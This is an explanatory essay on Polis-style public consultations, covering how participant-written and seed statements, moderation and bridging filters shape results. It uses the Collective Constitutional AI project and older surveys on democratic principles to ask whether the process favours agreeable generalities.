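# Participant-written statements in Polis-style exercises and their tilt toward agreeable generalities

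## How a Polis-style exercise works and what critics say goes wrong

Polis is an open-source web platform for finding out what a large group thinks about a question. Participants write short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on each other's. Software groups participants who voted alike and reports which statements divide the groups and which win support in all of them. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), the developers' own account, dates the platform to 2012 and describes its use in Taiwan as the most consequential. A civic project there called vTaiwan used it to consult the public on regulating Uber and Airbnb.

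In recent years, researchers and AI companies have used the same method to ask the public how chatbots should behave. The organizers keep the statements that every group supports, and those statements can become rules for training a model. Critics object that this produces agreeable generalities, which are statements that nearly everyone endorses but that do little to decide between real alternatives, whether those are positions people hold or answers a chatbot might give.

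### One exercise, step by step

Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, explains Polis with a toy question about whether cats or dogs make the better pet. The organizer writes the question, decides who gets the link, and usually enters a first batch of statements, called seed statements, such as "Dogs are more loyal" and "Cats require less care". Seeds give the first participants something to vote on and an idea of what a statement should look like. In the records of 119 Polis conversations that Gelauff studied, the median organizer had prepared 23 seeds before voting began.

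Participants see one statement at a time, on a card. Below the card is a box where they can add their own statement of up to 140 characters, and the instructions ask for a stand-alone idea, not a reply. Someone who thinks the whole debate is misguided might raise a different point, such as that rabbits are undervalued. There are no threads, and participants can't edit each other's statements. A participant who thinks a statement is nearly right can vote on it as it stands, pass, or write a rival version and hope that others see it.

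Moderators then admit or reject each new statement. Under strict moderation, participants see a statement only after the organizer approves it. Under permissive moderation, they see it immediately, and the organizer may remove it later. Gelauff found strict moderation in about half the conversations whose policy he could determine. Organizers cannot edit statements. To reword one, they must reject it and post a replacement, and the author is not told about the decision. The statement pool consists of all statements open to voting, including seeds.

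A routing rule chooses each participant's next statement at random, with weights that favor statements that are new, that separate the groups, or that people have tended to agree with. The weights matter because most people leave long before they have seen every statement. The median first visit lasts about four minutes, and in conversations where the pool keeps growing, the median participant votes on only 15 percent of the statements available.

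The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, where +1 means agree, −1 means disagree and 0 means pass. If a participant never saw a statement, the software fills the gap with that statement's average vote. It then uses principal components analysis to compress the table into a two-dimensional map on which people who voted alike lie close together, and divides the map into two to five clusters, which are the opinion groups. The groups are based only on votes, not on party, age or income. Most often there are two groups.

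The last step is selection. Polis's report to organizers can rank statements by group-aware consensus (GAC), a score that is high only when every opinion group tends to agree. This ranking is an example of a bridging filter, which is any rule that ranks or selects statements by their support across all the groups. Small and colleagues explain that the purpose is to stop a large group from outvoting a small one. The organizers decide what to do with the top-ranked statements.

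### Why participants write the items

Letting respondents write the questionnaire is unusual in polling, and the reason for it predates the AI projects. In *Wiki surveys*, Salganik and Levy (2012) wanted to fix a familiar weakness of polls. Fixed answers are easy to count, but people tend to choose only from the answers offered, so whoever writes the list limits what the survey can discover. Salganik and Levy cite an experiment on what people value in a job. When given five answers to choose from, virtually everyone picked one of them, but when asked to answer in their own words, nearly 60 percent named something that was not on the list. Interviews capture such answers but don't show how many other people share them.

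A wiki survey lets respondents add items and then puts those items to later respondents. Salganik and Levy wanted it to be greedy, collaborative and adaptive. A greedy survey accepts as much or as little as each person cares to give, while an ordinary questionnaire asks the same amount of everybody. A collaborative survey takes some of its content from respondents, and an adaptive one uses the answers so far to decide what to ask next. Small and colleagues claim that Polis has all three properties because participants can cast a handful of votes or many hundreds, participants write statements, and the routing rule draws on earlier votes. They see the benefit as letting participants define the dimensions of the conversation. A fixed list of questions would probably miss a division of opinion that the organizer hadn't thought of.

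Salganik and Levy tried the idea on their own website, All Our Ideas. New York City's government used it to ask residents how to make the city greener, starting with 25 ideas from officials. Residents added 464, of which the city accepted 244. The residents' ideas scored lower on average than the officials' but took eight of the top ten places, because there were far more of them and their quality varied more. The winner called for a ban on fracking, a method of drilling for oil and gas, in the area that supplies the city's drinking water. This was more specific than the officials' version would have been, since one of them remarked that his office would have written "protect the watershed" and left fracking out. A parallel OECD survey on education points toward more general wording. A staff member there noticed that the top priorities had come out in "sort of constitutional language".

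All Our Ideas shows participants two ideas and asks which is better, so they can't simply like everything. Salganik and Levy counted this among its practical benefits. In Polis, participants judge each statement on its own and may agree with every one. The Polis developers call the paired format ideal for ideas that people generally agree with but rank differently.

### From a Polis conversation to a trained model

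The Collective Constitutional AI (CCAI) project used the results of a Polis conversation to build a working chatbot. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works to bring public input into AI development, invited a sample of US adults to help pick rules for an AI chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 people took part, chosen to be representative in age, gender, income and geography, and screened for some familiarity with generative AI. They started from 21 seed statements, contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the pool to 275 statements. The software found two opinion groups, and the team took the statements with the highest GAC, merged those that overlapped, and reworded the result as 75 principles.

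The project aimed to reduce the developer's control over the model's rules. Anthropic's employees had put together the constitution that Claude was then using, and *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's announcement of the project, describes the developers' role in choosing values as "outsized". CIP saw written principles as a way for the public to steer a model directly and understand the rules it follows. The team built a prototype with another platform, All Our Ideas, and debated using it right up to the launch before dropping it.

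A constitution here is a written list of principles used to train or guide an AI model. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a second model, the grader, compares two possible responses to each prompt in a database. It is given a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful" and picks the response that fits it better. These picks are used to train a preference model to score responses, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give responses that score well. A principle therefore has an effect only through choices between particular pairs of responses. When it favors neither response, the grader must still pick one, so something other than the principle determines the choice. The CCAI team trained one model on the public's list and another on Anthropic's. The two behaved alike on most tests, but the public's model showed less social bias.

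### The complaint, taken apart

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, accept that CCAI gave a constitution more legitimacy, but they call its principles "high-level and vague". They argue that a model's values should be clear enough for outsiders to audit, which rules out values that bridge differences by being "nebulous, ambiguous, or vapid". Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, reviewed ten projects on public participation that OpenAI had funded. Almost all were variations on Polis, and most assumed that the goal was a set of abstract principles backed by consensus. Moats and Ganguly suspect that values become less useful for action as they become more universal. Republicans and Democrats might both hold that the wisdom of elders is important, but that agreement would not help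 a chatbot with its everyday tasks. They direct that remark at the Meaning Alignment Institute, where Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman developed an interview method meant to avoid vagueness, so the problem, if it is real, is not limited to Polis.

How much harm a bland statement does depends on how it is used. According to Moats and Ganguly, the people behind vTaiwan treat statements as a starting point for negotiation in person. A bland statement does little damage there, since the negotiators can fill in what it leaves open. When statements go into a constitution, a grader model fills the gaps by itself each time it compares a pair of responses.

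The critics do not always distinguish between the steps of the procedure. Klingefjord and colleagues present six comments as shared values that CCAI surfaced. Huang and colleagues list one of them, that the AI should not give advice, among the statements rejected for low agreement. Another, on rectifying historical injustices, was a seed statement and is not among the 75 principles. A vague statement in the pool does not show that the selection rule favors vagueness. The complaint combines three claims that need separate tests.

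Perhaps participants write bland, agreeable statements to begin with. Of the 21,432 statements in Gelauff's collection with at least ten votes from people other than the author, 81.7 percent drew more agreement than disagreement. That figure doesn't establish that the statements were bland, because a statement can be popular without being bland, as the ban on fracking showed.

The organizers and their software may also add to the tilt. Seed statements serve as examples, moderators reject some statements, and the routing rule shows statements more often if people have already agreed with them. Any of these could make the pool more agreeable than what participants wrote, or less agreeable. CCAI's organizers, for example, tagged several of their own seeds as potentially controversial and included them for that reason.

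Critics argue most forcefully that the bridging filter promotes the blandest statements in the pool. Two statements from CCAI fit this claim. One would have had the AI put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other would have had it put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Either would have told a model what to do in a conflict, but both failed for lack of consensus across the groups. Some researchers build the same suspicion into their tools. *Agora* (2026), which describes a system for teaching people to find consensus, includes a warning in its scoring rubric that an ambiguous statement such as "the wage should be fair" may have high support but low quality. This is an assumption, but researchers can test it, because *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) scores statements from Polis conversations for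 ambiguity, and the votes on those conversations are published.

The remedy depends on which claim is true. If participants write platitudes from the start, a better selection rule won't help, because there will be no better statements to select. A sharper opening question won't help if the filter is at fault, because the filter will discard the sharper statements that the question produces.

### Four kinds of agreeable generality

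"Vague" covers several different defects, and the 75 CCAI principles contain examples of at least four.

The statement "Choose the response that is most fair and impartial" is ambiguous, meaning that readers disagree about what it permits or forbids in particular cases. Asked whether climate change is real, a chatbot might give both camps equal room or might report the scientific consensus, and different readers would call different answers fair. Huang and colleagues concede that people may agree on a principle at a high level and disagree about how to implement it. An ambiguous principle can still have a large effect on a model's behavior. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recounts an experiment in which a single principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity, produced a fairly well-aligned model. According to the paper, though, nobody can predict well how the model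 will apply that principle.

Other principles are clear but have no opponents. One favors a response that "asks for additional clarification from the user" when the question is unclear. It is hard to imagine a political faction against that, so the principle settles no public dispute. It may still improve a chatbot. When the CCAI team told their model that the weather was "squirbly", it asked them to rephrase.

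The principle "Choose the response that has the least jealousy towards humans" is clear, but a chatbot asked for a soup recipe will hardly ever give a jealous answer. Almost every pair of likely responses already satisfies the principle, so it doesn't help the grader choose between them. Whether a principle is useful therefore depends on the prompts as well as the wording. Anthropic admits that it was probably a mistake to train both models on the same prompt database, since some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts.

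The principle "Choose the response that is as helpful to the user as possible" has a different gap, because it doesn't specify what to give up for helpfulness. Another principle on the list is to avoid encouraging unlawful acts, and the two conflict when a user wants help with such an act. The team included each principle independently of the rest and, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, left the trade-offs to the model. The two rejected statements on liberty and the common good did specify what should give way.

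Evidence about one of these defects does not settle whether a principle has the others. If a panel of readers applied each principle to a set of cases, their disagreements would expose the problem with the fairness principle, but not the one with the jealousy principle, because they would agree at once on how to apply it. Comparing the chatbot's ordinary answers would expose the problem with the jealousy principle, but would not show whether anyone disputes the rule about asking for clarification. Vote counts cannot distinguish the clarification rule from the fairness principle, since both drew wide agreement. The helpfulness principle could pass all of these checks if none of the test cases made helpfulness conflict with something else.

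## Choosing the question and writing the seed statements

Before anyone votes, an organizer has to decide what to ask and which statements to show the first participants. Participants can add statements later, but they can't change the question, and most read other people's statements before writing their own.

### How broad the question should be

The Polis developers worry more about narrow questions than broad ones. Small and colleagues warn that an overly narrow prompt, such as "Should we change the time for this meeting?", can produce a conversation "lacking in dimensionality". Almost any reply to that question is a version of yes or no, so the votes on one statement predict the votes on all the others, and the map of opinion reduces to a single line with a group at each end. They also rule out leading questions, such as "Should we ban all guns?", and questions that ask for a ranking,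 such as what color to paint a bike shed.

The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, gives similar advice on its guidance page *Prompt*. A topic that is too small won't produce interesting results, and Polis works best on controversial issues where people hold many different views. A question can still be fairly specific, as in the page's example of how to protect and restore biodiversity over the next 50 years.

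Small and colleagues say that a question as general as "What problems are you facing?" can work, but only if the participants understand the context, as a group of employees would. Employees might name a broken printer or a manager who keeps canceling meetings, because they deal with these problems every week. The vTaiwan conversation on Uber had a similar advantage because its organizers invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers. The points that won broad support included a requirement that drivers carry liability insurance.

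The CCAI team asked participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The team explained in the instructions that the rules would be used to train a chatbot, and that the AI researchers running the exercise wanted its behavior to match the public's values. This was about as broad as the question for employees, but the participants had less to draw on. To take part, they had to have read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family in recent months, but they didn't have to have used a chatbot. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey cited by Huang and colleagues, 58 percent of Americans knew of ChatGPT, and Pew reported in its headline that few had tried it. The team also didn't show participants examples of a chatbot's answers. Huang and colleagues later listed this as something they could have done better, since examples would have helped people connect abstract principles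 with behavior.

People who have never seen a chatbot mishandle a request can still say what a good helper is like. CCAI participants wrote that AI should be respectful, fair and "good oriented", statements that would also suit a nurse or a bank clerk. Other statements had different problems. Some participants wanted the AI to keep up with current events, which a rule of conduct can't bring about, and one proposed that AI should be an ordained minister.

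A question's breadth alone doesn't explain the platitudes, though. New York's question about making the city greener was at least as open, and residents answered it by proposing a ban on fracking. They were writing about their own city and drinking water.

The organizers asked for "rules," which also accounts for some of the generality in the answers. A rule has to hold across many cases, and a very specific one would seldom have applied to the prompts in CCAI's training database.

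Huang and colleagues suggest that templates, categories or more specific questions might have produced more precise principles. For example, the organizers could have asked what a chatbot should do when a user describes symptoms and wants a diagnosis. That question leaves room for many views, as Polis requires, and gives participants a situation to picture. But the organizers would then be choosing the situations, and participants with other concerns would have less opportunity to raise them. The team ran the full exercise with only one question, so it couldn't measure how much a sharper one would have changed the results.

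Organizers can give participants more context without making the question longer. The Computational Democracy Project warns that people probably won't read a long description and that it may put them off, so it suggests putting background material in the invitation email or on the web page around the survey. The CCAI team had built such a page, with instructions and answers to frequent questions, and could have added a few sample conversations to it.

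### What the 21 seeds looked like

Participants also learn from the seeds what sort of answer the organizers want. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) describes seeds as setting a conversation's tone. The CCAI team ran pilots with no seeds and found that participants were often confused and proposed statements outside the scope of the exercise.

Huang and colleagues don't report how many people took part in those pilots or how many of their statements were unsuitable, so the size of the effect is unknown. The team also had trouble in pilots without the screening questions. In Anthropic's announcement, they quote a rambling submission from these pilots that mentions going on vacation. They don't say whether the two sets of pilots overlapped. If the pilots did overlap, the lack of screening may have caused some of the confusion that the team blamed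 on the lack of seed statements.

For the real exercise, the team wrote 21 seed statements and tagged them as a rough check that they covered a range. Most had more than one tag.

| Tag | Number of seeds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes desired behavior | 11 | "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible." |
| Avoids undesired behavior | 9 | "The AI should not say racist or sexist things." |
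| Rights or respect | 3 | "The AI should not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty." |
| Specific to language models | 4 | "The AI shouldn't act like it has an identity like a human's." |
| Related to existential risk | 3 | "The AI shouldn't act in a way that might threaten humanity." |
| Potentially controversial | 8 | "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities." |
| Inspired by Anthropic's constitution | 7 | "The AI should be respectful of non-Western perspectives." |

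The project was meant to reduce the developer's control over the rules, yet seven of the examples, a third of the total, came from the developer's rules. The team considered only two of the seven potentially controversial. The other five include the seed against endorsing torture and another against being threatening or aggressive, which hardly anyone would oppose.

The eight potentially controversial seeds suggest that the organizers did not simply give participants platitudes. They include the opposed pair on liberty and the common good, and a statement that the AI should protect free speech even when the content might be harmful or offensive. But a statement can divide people and still be vague. Two readers who agree that the AI should prioritize marginalized communities might disagree completely about what that means when a user wants help with a cover letter. Unlike a rule about asking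 for clarification, the controversial seeds had opponents, but most of these seeds were no clearer about what a chatbot should do.

The team did not tag seeds by how specific they were. Three seeds name a subject area: political controversies, conspiracy theories, and professional advice such as medical or legal advice. All 21 begin with "The AI should" or "The AI shouldn't", and most state a quality or duty without conditions. The team chose this form because they found it clearer to participants than "Choose the response that", the wording they needed for training. The form allows conditions. A participant could have written that the AI should explain tax law to a user who wants to dodge a tax but go no further, but none of the seeds described a particular user with a particular request.

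### Whether the seeds made a difference

Huang and colleagues argue that the seeds probably did not materially affect the final output. The pool grew to 275 statements after moderation, and only the first few voters would have been more likely to see seeds than participants' statements.

The arithmetic partly supports them. Seeds made up about 8 percent of the moderated pool, so someone who cast the average 34 votes on statements drawn evenly from it would have seen two or three seeds. The real number was probably higher, because seeds come first and, as Small and colleagues acknowledge, early statements collect a disproportionate share of votes. Even so, GAC scores each statement on its own votes, so extra votes on seeds would not directly have lowered the scores of participants' statements.

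However, seeds can also affect the outcome by becoming part of it. In Anthropic's announcement, Huang and colleagues give examples of principles on which the public's constitution resembles Anthropic's, including one about respecting human rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment. That principle is a reworded seed, which the team had adapted from Anthropic's constitution. Participants endorsed it with their votes, but its presence among the examples doesn't show that they would have thought of it.

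Seed statements may also influence the opinion groups. If people split over the seeds on liberty and the common good, those votes would have pushed them apart on the map, and every other statement would then have needed support from the resulting groups.

The dilution argument is weakest against the possibility that seeds taught people what kind of sentence to write. Polis normally lets participants add statements from the start, but the CCAI team required them to vote on 30 statements first, or on all the statements if there were fewer than 30. According to Huang and colleagues, the rule helped reduce duplicates and nonsense, but it also gave every writer a set of examples. Until the pool passed 30 statements, nobody could write anything without first voting on all 21 seeds. The early writers' statements then served as examples for later participants, so a style could spread to people who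 saw hardly any seeds.

Huang and colleagues credit the seed statements with drawing useful statements out of participants after the confusion in the pilots. According to the announcement, the team also included new statements that might guide people toward a broader range of values. If participants can learn from the seeds what is in scope and draw on a broader range of values because of them, they can presumably also learn from them to write one-line duties with no conditions.

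It's hard to tell from the finished pool whether the seeds influenced what participants wrote. Many of the participants' statements have the same form as the seeds, but moderators rewrote some of them to fit. For example, "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users." The team published its data from before and after processing, so a researcher could check whether the earliest submissions resemble the seeds more than later ones do. A better test would randomly assign participants to separate conversations with the same question but different seeds, one set abstract and the other describing particular requests to a chatbot. If participants wrote platitudes in both conversations, the seeds would probably not be the cause.

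The 30-vote rule may also have changed who wrote. In the conversations Gelauff studied, fewer than one in six participants wrote anything, and the median participant cast 28 votes on a first visit, so about half would have left before CCAI's text box opened. CCAI, which recruited through a survey company and asked for contributions in its instructions, collected slightly more than one statement per participant on average. Someone who chooses to write in an ordinary Polis conversation probably thinks something is missing. Some CCAI participants may have had nothing to add and written something general because the instructions asked for it.

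### How other organizers write seeds

CCAI was a single conversation with an unusual purpose. Gelauff gives the broadest picture of what organizers usually do. There is no public index of Polis conversations, partly because anyone can run the software on their own server, so he searched the web for traces of them and downloaded the vote records that organizers had made public. He found 329 sets of files, which left 271 conversations after he removed duplicates and a few unusable sets and added one that an organizer had published as a spreadsheet. For most of the analysis he used the 119 conversations that had at least 100 voters, one clear period of voting and no sign of unreliable data. These contain about 6.9 million votes in total, and the median conversation had 332 participants, 128 statements and 11 days of voting.

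The 119 conversations exclude those whose organizers kept the results private, and one Slovak organization, DEMDIS, ran 22 of them, so they are not a random sample. The files seldom record when things happened, so Gelauff had to infer, for example, when a moderator approved a statement from when other people began voting on it. He also cautions that causes are hard to establish without a controlled trial. His figures can show how organizers tend to seed a conversation, but not what would have happened if they had seeded it differently.

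Gelauff counts a statement as an opening seed if the organizer wrote it before anyone had voted on another person's statement. Of the 119 conversations, 118 had at least one opening seed. The median was 23, the middle half of conversations had between 16 and 32, and one had 142. CCAI's total of 21 was therefore typical.

The share of the pool that organizers wrote in advance varies far more. Opening seeds made up 17.6 percent of the final pool in the median conversation, between 4 and 32 percent in the middle half of conversations, and 77 percent in the highest case. CCAI's share, about 8 percent, is below the median, so even the part of the dilution argument that holds for CCAI is weaker for a typical Polis conversation. But a large share of seeds doesn't necessarily make a pool blander, because participants in these conversations agreed with opening seeds less often than with each other's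 statements.

Practitioners advise organizers to write seeds that cover a range of opinion. Polis' *Seed Comments*, a page from the platform's older documentation, recommends entering comments on both sides of the issue. A Slovak worksheet, DEMDIS's *Príprava Polis diskusie*, gives a procedure for this. Organizers first write down the problem, the values at stake and where the conflict lies, and then list alternative ways to frame the question. They also note, for internal use, how they expect participants to divide and where consensus might emerge. Then they draft seeds and sort up to 30 of the most relevant into a table with columns for statements in favor, statements against and statements likely to win consensus. The rows cover the status quo, values, areas of discussion and solutions.

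An outside judge could tell from a completed worksheet which framings the organizers had rejected and whether they had filled only the consensus column. CCAI's published tags allow part of this check. They show which seeds the team expected to be controversial, but don't match each of these seeds with an opposing statement. Only the seeds on liberty and the common good directly oppose each other.

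In *Facilitating a Polis Conversation*, an experienced facilitator says that people take the seeds as permission to write certain kinds of statement, so an organizer who wants informal or even silly contributions should seed some. The facilitator also recommends leaving gaps that participants will want to fill, and starting seeds with "I feel" or "I believe", because some people know how they feel but freeze when asked what "we should do". This advice comes from field notes written up with ChatGPT's help, and the facilitator offers no measurements to support it.

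If the facilitator is right, CCAI's seeds set an unhelpful tone. A participant who felt free to talk about feelings might have complained that chatbots lecture people who ask about alcohol. Someone would have to reword that complaint before a grader could use it, but it starts from a situation in which a chatbot has to choose what to do. CCAI's seeds were also nearly all abstract. The facilitator sees a tension between abstract statements, which help people recognize what they share, and concrete ones, which test that common ground against real cases and sometimes reveal unexpected agreement.

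Organizers can still make corrections after voting opens by adding statements of their own. They added statements later in 61 percent of the conversations that Gelauff studied, with a median of nine in those conversations. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* describes active facilitators adding clarifying statements in response to what participants have written. If several people write that the AI should be fair, an organizer could add one statement that fairness means giving both sides of the climate debate equal room and another that it means reporting the scientific consensus. The votes on those two statements would show how far participants agree on what fairness means.

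## What participants write and why others agree with it

Participants write most of the statements in a typical Polis conversation. Blandness is hard to measure across thousands of statements, so the best large-scale evidence on what participants write comes from counting how often others agree with it.

### Participants' statements compared with seeds

Gelauff compared participants' statements with the opening seed statements, counting only statements with at least seven votes. A majority of voters agreed with 84.2 percent of the approved participant statements, compared with 70.1 percent of the seeds. Disagreements made up 17.0 percent of the votes on participants' statements and 29.4 percent of the votes on seeds.

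Critics could take this as a sign that participants write to please. Gelauff suggests that people who have just read many agreeable statements may feel pressure to frame their own so that most will accept it. His data also allow a rough check on whether authors believe what they submit. Polis automatically records authors as agreeing with their own statements, so Gelauff predicted their real opinions from their votes on earlier statements that had divided people in similar ways. For 18.5 percent of the statements he could score, he predicted that the author would disagree. Some of these authors may have been trying out a view they didn't hold. But predictions from short voting records will often be wrong, and people can sincerely believe the platitudes they write.

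The seeds may be the unusual statements. Some organizers seed opposed pairs, such as CCAI's on liberty and the common good. A consistent voter can agree with only one statement in such a pair, so if an organizer seeded only opposed pairs, at most half the seeds could win a majority. If so, organizers lowered the figure for seeds on purpose, and 84.2 percent may be the usual figure for sincere statements.

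The statements that organizers add after voting opens give this reading some support. A majority agreed with 81.6 percent of them, which is close to the figure for participants' statements. However, one conversation supplied half of these later statements, and without it the figure falls to 77.1 percent. Some of them also probably began as participants' ideas, since a participant's statement counts as the organizer's once it is reworded.

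The comparison is also not quite fair, because participants' statements had to get past a moderator and the seeds did not, but moderation probably explains little of the difference in disagreement. Gelauff compared other statements in the same conversations with 1,212 that moderators had rejected after at least ten people had voted on them. The rejected statements drew less agreement, mostly because more people passed. Disagreement was only 2.6 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Including such statements would not bring disagreement with participants' statements, now 17.0 percent, close to the 29.4 percent for seeds. The check leaves out statements that moderators rejected before anyone could vote, which may have been more divisive.

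Routing could matter more, because the routing rule normally favors statements that people have agreed with. An unpopular participant statement may therefore collect few votes, while seeds collect votes early on. Gelauff notes that a software error turned this preference off between March 2025 and July 2026. If routing causes much of the gap, the gap should be smaller in conversations from that period.

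Until someone makes that comparison, the simplest explanation for much of the gap is that organizers seed controversial statements on purpose, as they often say they do. The figures show that participants seldom wrote statements that most others rejected, which doesn't necessarily mean they wrote platitudes.

### What people asked for in CCAI

Huang and colleagues published a table of CCAI statements that they considered repetitive and merged. These are the largest groups, along with a smaller one on disability.

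| Theme | Number of statements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, factuality and honesty | 13 | "The AI should be honest"; "Ai should not lie" |
| Objectivity or lack of bias | 10 | "AI should not have bias"; "The AI should be unbiased" |
| Humans' authority over AI | 9 | "AI should never control humans"; "The AI must respect human autonomy" |
| Avoiding harm | 6 | "The ai should not hurt humans"; "The AI should never be harmful to anyone" |
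| Benefiting humans | 6 | "AI should only be used as a tool for good" |
| Access for people with disabilities | 3 | "AI should be accessible for people with disabilities" |

About a third of the statements in the full table are about honesty or objectivity. Participants wrote 12 of the 13 statements on honesty, and the other was a seed statement that the AI should never provide information unless it was very confident about it. Most of the participants' statements on honesty name a virtue without describing when it would be hard to practice.

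The table includes only statements that passed moderation and had high enough GAC to be selected, so they were bound to be agreeable and aren't a fair sample of everything people submitted. But moderators had also removed many duplicates, so even more people may have asked for honesty than the table suggests.

Small and colleagues say that duplicate statements become more likely as the pool grows, because people can't see everything that others have written. A CCAI participant who had voted on 30 statements had seen about 11 percent of the final pool of 275. Someone could write "The AI should tell the truth" without knowing that several others had made the same request. Repeated statements are therefore some evidence of what comes to mind first when people think about a good chatbot.

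Participants' first ideas can still be useful. One participant wrote that the AI should state that it doesn't have definite answers to everything. Under that rule, a chatbot that doesn't know who won a local election in 1950 should say so rather than make a confident guess. Another wanted the AI to admit to flaws, which would help a grader choose between two responses to a user who has just pointed out a mistake.

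The objectivity group has a different problem because two of its statements can conflict. One is that the AI should present all sides of a situation, and the other is that it should "state only proven facts". If a user asked whether the moon landing was faked, a question the CCAI team tried on its models, a chatbot following the first statement might present the case for the hoax theory, but one following the second would dismiss it. Participants never had to choose between the two statements, and versions of both ended up in the constitution.

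Participants in CCAI also wrote controversial statements. One was that AI should not be trained with the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion, and another was that AI should have emotion. Neither reached the model because too few people agreed with them.

Still, there was a lot of agreement before any selection took place. Huang and colleagues calculated a polarization index for each statement by taking the difference between the shares of "agree" and "disagree" votes and subtracting it from 1, so an even split scores 1 and a unanimous vote scores 0. The median was 0.25, which means that for half the statements, one side led by at least 75 percentage points. The index doesn't distinguish statements that nearly everyone agreed with from ones that nearly everyone disagreed with, but it shows that few statements split the participants evenly.

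Huang and colleagues see this agreement as a sign of common ground that could transcend partisan divides. A critic would say that people agreed because doing so committed them to very little. The votes are consistent with both interpretations, and political scientists faced the same difficulty long before anyone trained a chatbot.

### Agreeing on principles and disagreeing about cases

In the 1950s, many political theorists held that democracy could survive only if citizens agreed on its basic principles. Prothro and Grigg tested whether citizens did agree in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy* (1960). They interviewed registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida, and asked them to agree or disagree with a series of statements, much as Polis does.

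Some of the statements were abstract, such as that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy, or that "the minority should be free to criticize majority decisions". Prothro and Grigg then wrote ten statements that applied these principles to particular cases. These included whether only taxpayers should vote in a referendum on a tax-funded project, whether a person should be allowed to make a speech in the city against churches and religion, and whether a Communist should be allowed to run for mayor. They chose cases in which the abstract principle implied a clear answer. For instance, anyone who believes all citizens should have an equal chance to influence policy ought to reject a referendum for taxpayers only.

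Agreement reached 98 percent on some questions, but Prothro and Grigg found that the consensus covered only "a few general and vague formulations". Most people did not accept that every vote should count equally once the question became specific, and there was no general agreement on equal freedom of speech. Prothro and Grigg had expected this, and remarked that they were probably demonstrating something obvious that political theorists had overlooked.

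*Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, a later discussion of the study, reports that the agreement on abstract principles also held across differences of community, education, income, age, sex and party. This matters for Polis because a bridging filter selects for that pattern. If all of Prothro and Grigg's statements had been in one pool, the abstract ones would probably have ranked highest.

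Ann Arbor and Tallahassee are both university towns, and their voters were better educated than most Americans, but later surveys found something similar. The lecture slides *Measurement and Theory of Democratic Attitudes* summarize a 1964 study by the political scientist Herbert McClosky, based on surveys of several thousand people. Both politically active people and the general public overwhelmingly supported abstract principles. The politically active also largely agreed on the "rules of the game", the procedures that democratic politics should follow, but agreement among the general public fell below 75 percent.

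The pattern has lasted, at least for free speech. Naked Capitalism's *Americans Love Free Speech, Survey Finds* compares American polls from 1939 and 2024. In both years, the vast majority agreed that democracy requires freedom of speech, but only about half agreed that anybody should be allowed to speak on any subject at any time.

Two of CCAI's seed statements show a similar contrast. The one on human rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment entered the public's constitution in reworded form. The one on free speech mentioned harmful or offensive content, where free speech becomes controversial, and it is not among the constitution's 75 principles. This is what one would expect from the older surveys, but two statements are weak evidence, and these two differ in more than how abstract they are.

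These surveys help explain why people agree with general statements, but not why participants write them, because the researchers wrote all the statements. The surveys also don't show that agreement on a principle is worthless, since a person who believes in free speech but would stop a Communist from speaking may still apply the principle in most other cases.

The speed of voting probably makes agreement easier. In the conversations Gelauff studied, the median first visit left only eight or nine seconds for each vote. That is enough time to recognize a good principle, but hardly enough to think of a case where it would lead to a bad result. Gelauff also found that, for statements of similar length and controversy, people took about 10 percent longer to vote against the majority than with it. Perhaps agreeing is the easy default and disagreeing takes some thought. People in a minority may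 also hesitate because they know their view is unusual.

### Specific statements that won broad support

If people agreed only with generalities, specific proposals would never do well in these exercises. Some do.

The best-known example is the 2015 vTaiwan consultation on Uber. Close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements, of which 98 remained after moderation. The software found two opinion groups, one for Uber and one against it. They disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated well enough and whether its drivers were safer than taxi drivers, but both supported requiring drivers to carry liability insurance. Insurance costs money, a regulator can check whether a driver has it, and a government could hardly require it without changing anything.

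Participants on both sides also agreed with generalities, such as that safety was important and that regulation should be fair. Small and colleagues note that several topics won majority support in one form and divided people in another. For example, the anti-Uber group rejected a statement that taxi drivers have bad manners but accepted that taxi service could be improved.

This resembles Prothro and Grigg's finding, except that the divisive version was less useful. "Taxi drivers have bad manners" splits the public and gives a regulator nothing to act on. Much of the division in the Uber conversation came from statements that blamed or praised one side, and people agreed more easily on what drivers should have to do. Choosing statements that everyone supports can therefore remove insults as well as hard choices.

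The routing rule also can't explain the agreement on insurance, because Polis did not yet have one. But moderators removed about half the statements, and the developers then advised them to limit the number more strictly than they do now. Small and colleagues built Polis and chose this conversation to show what it could do. The conversation is good evidence that a concrete proposal can win support across a sharp divide, but not that this happens often.

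Salganik and Levy studied two larger collections of ideas on All Our Ideas. In New York, residents wrote eight of the top ten ideas, although their ideas scored lower on average than the organizers'. The OECD's survey on education showed the same pattern, with respondents writing seven of the top ten. In both surveys, participants also wrote some of the worst ideas.

The top-ten count slightly overstates how well participants' ideas did. Residents wrote 91 percent of the ideas in New York's final pool, and respondents wrote 81 percent of the OECD's. In both surveys, participants' share of the top ten was slightly smaller than their share of the pool. The benefit of letting them write was a few very good ideas that would otherwise have been missing.

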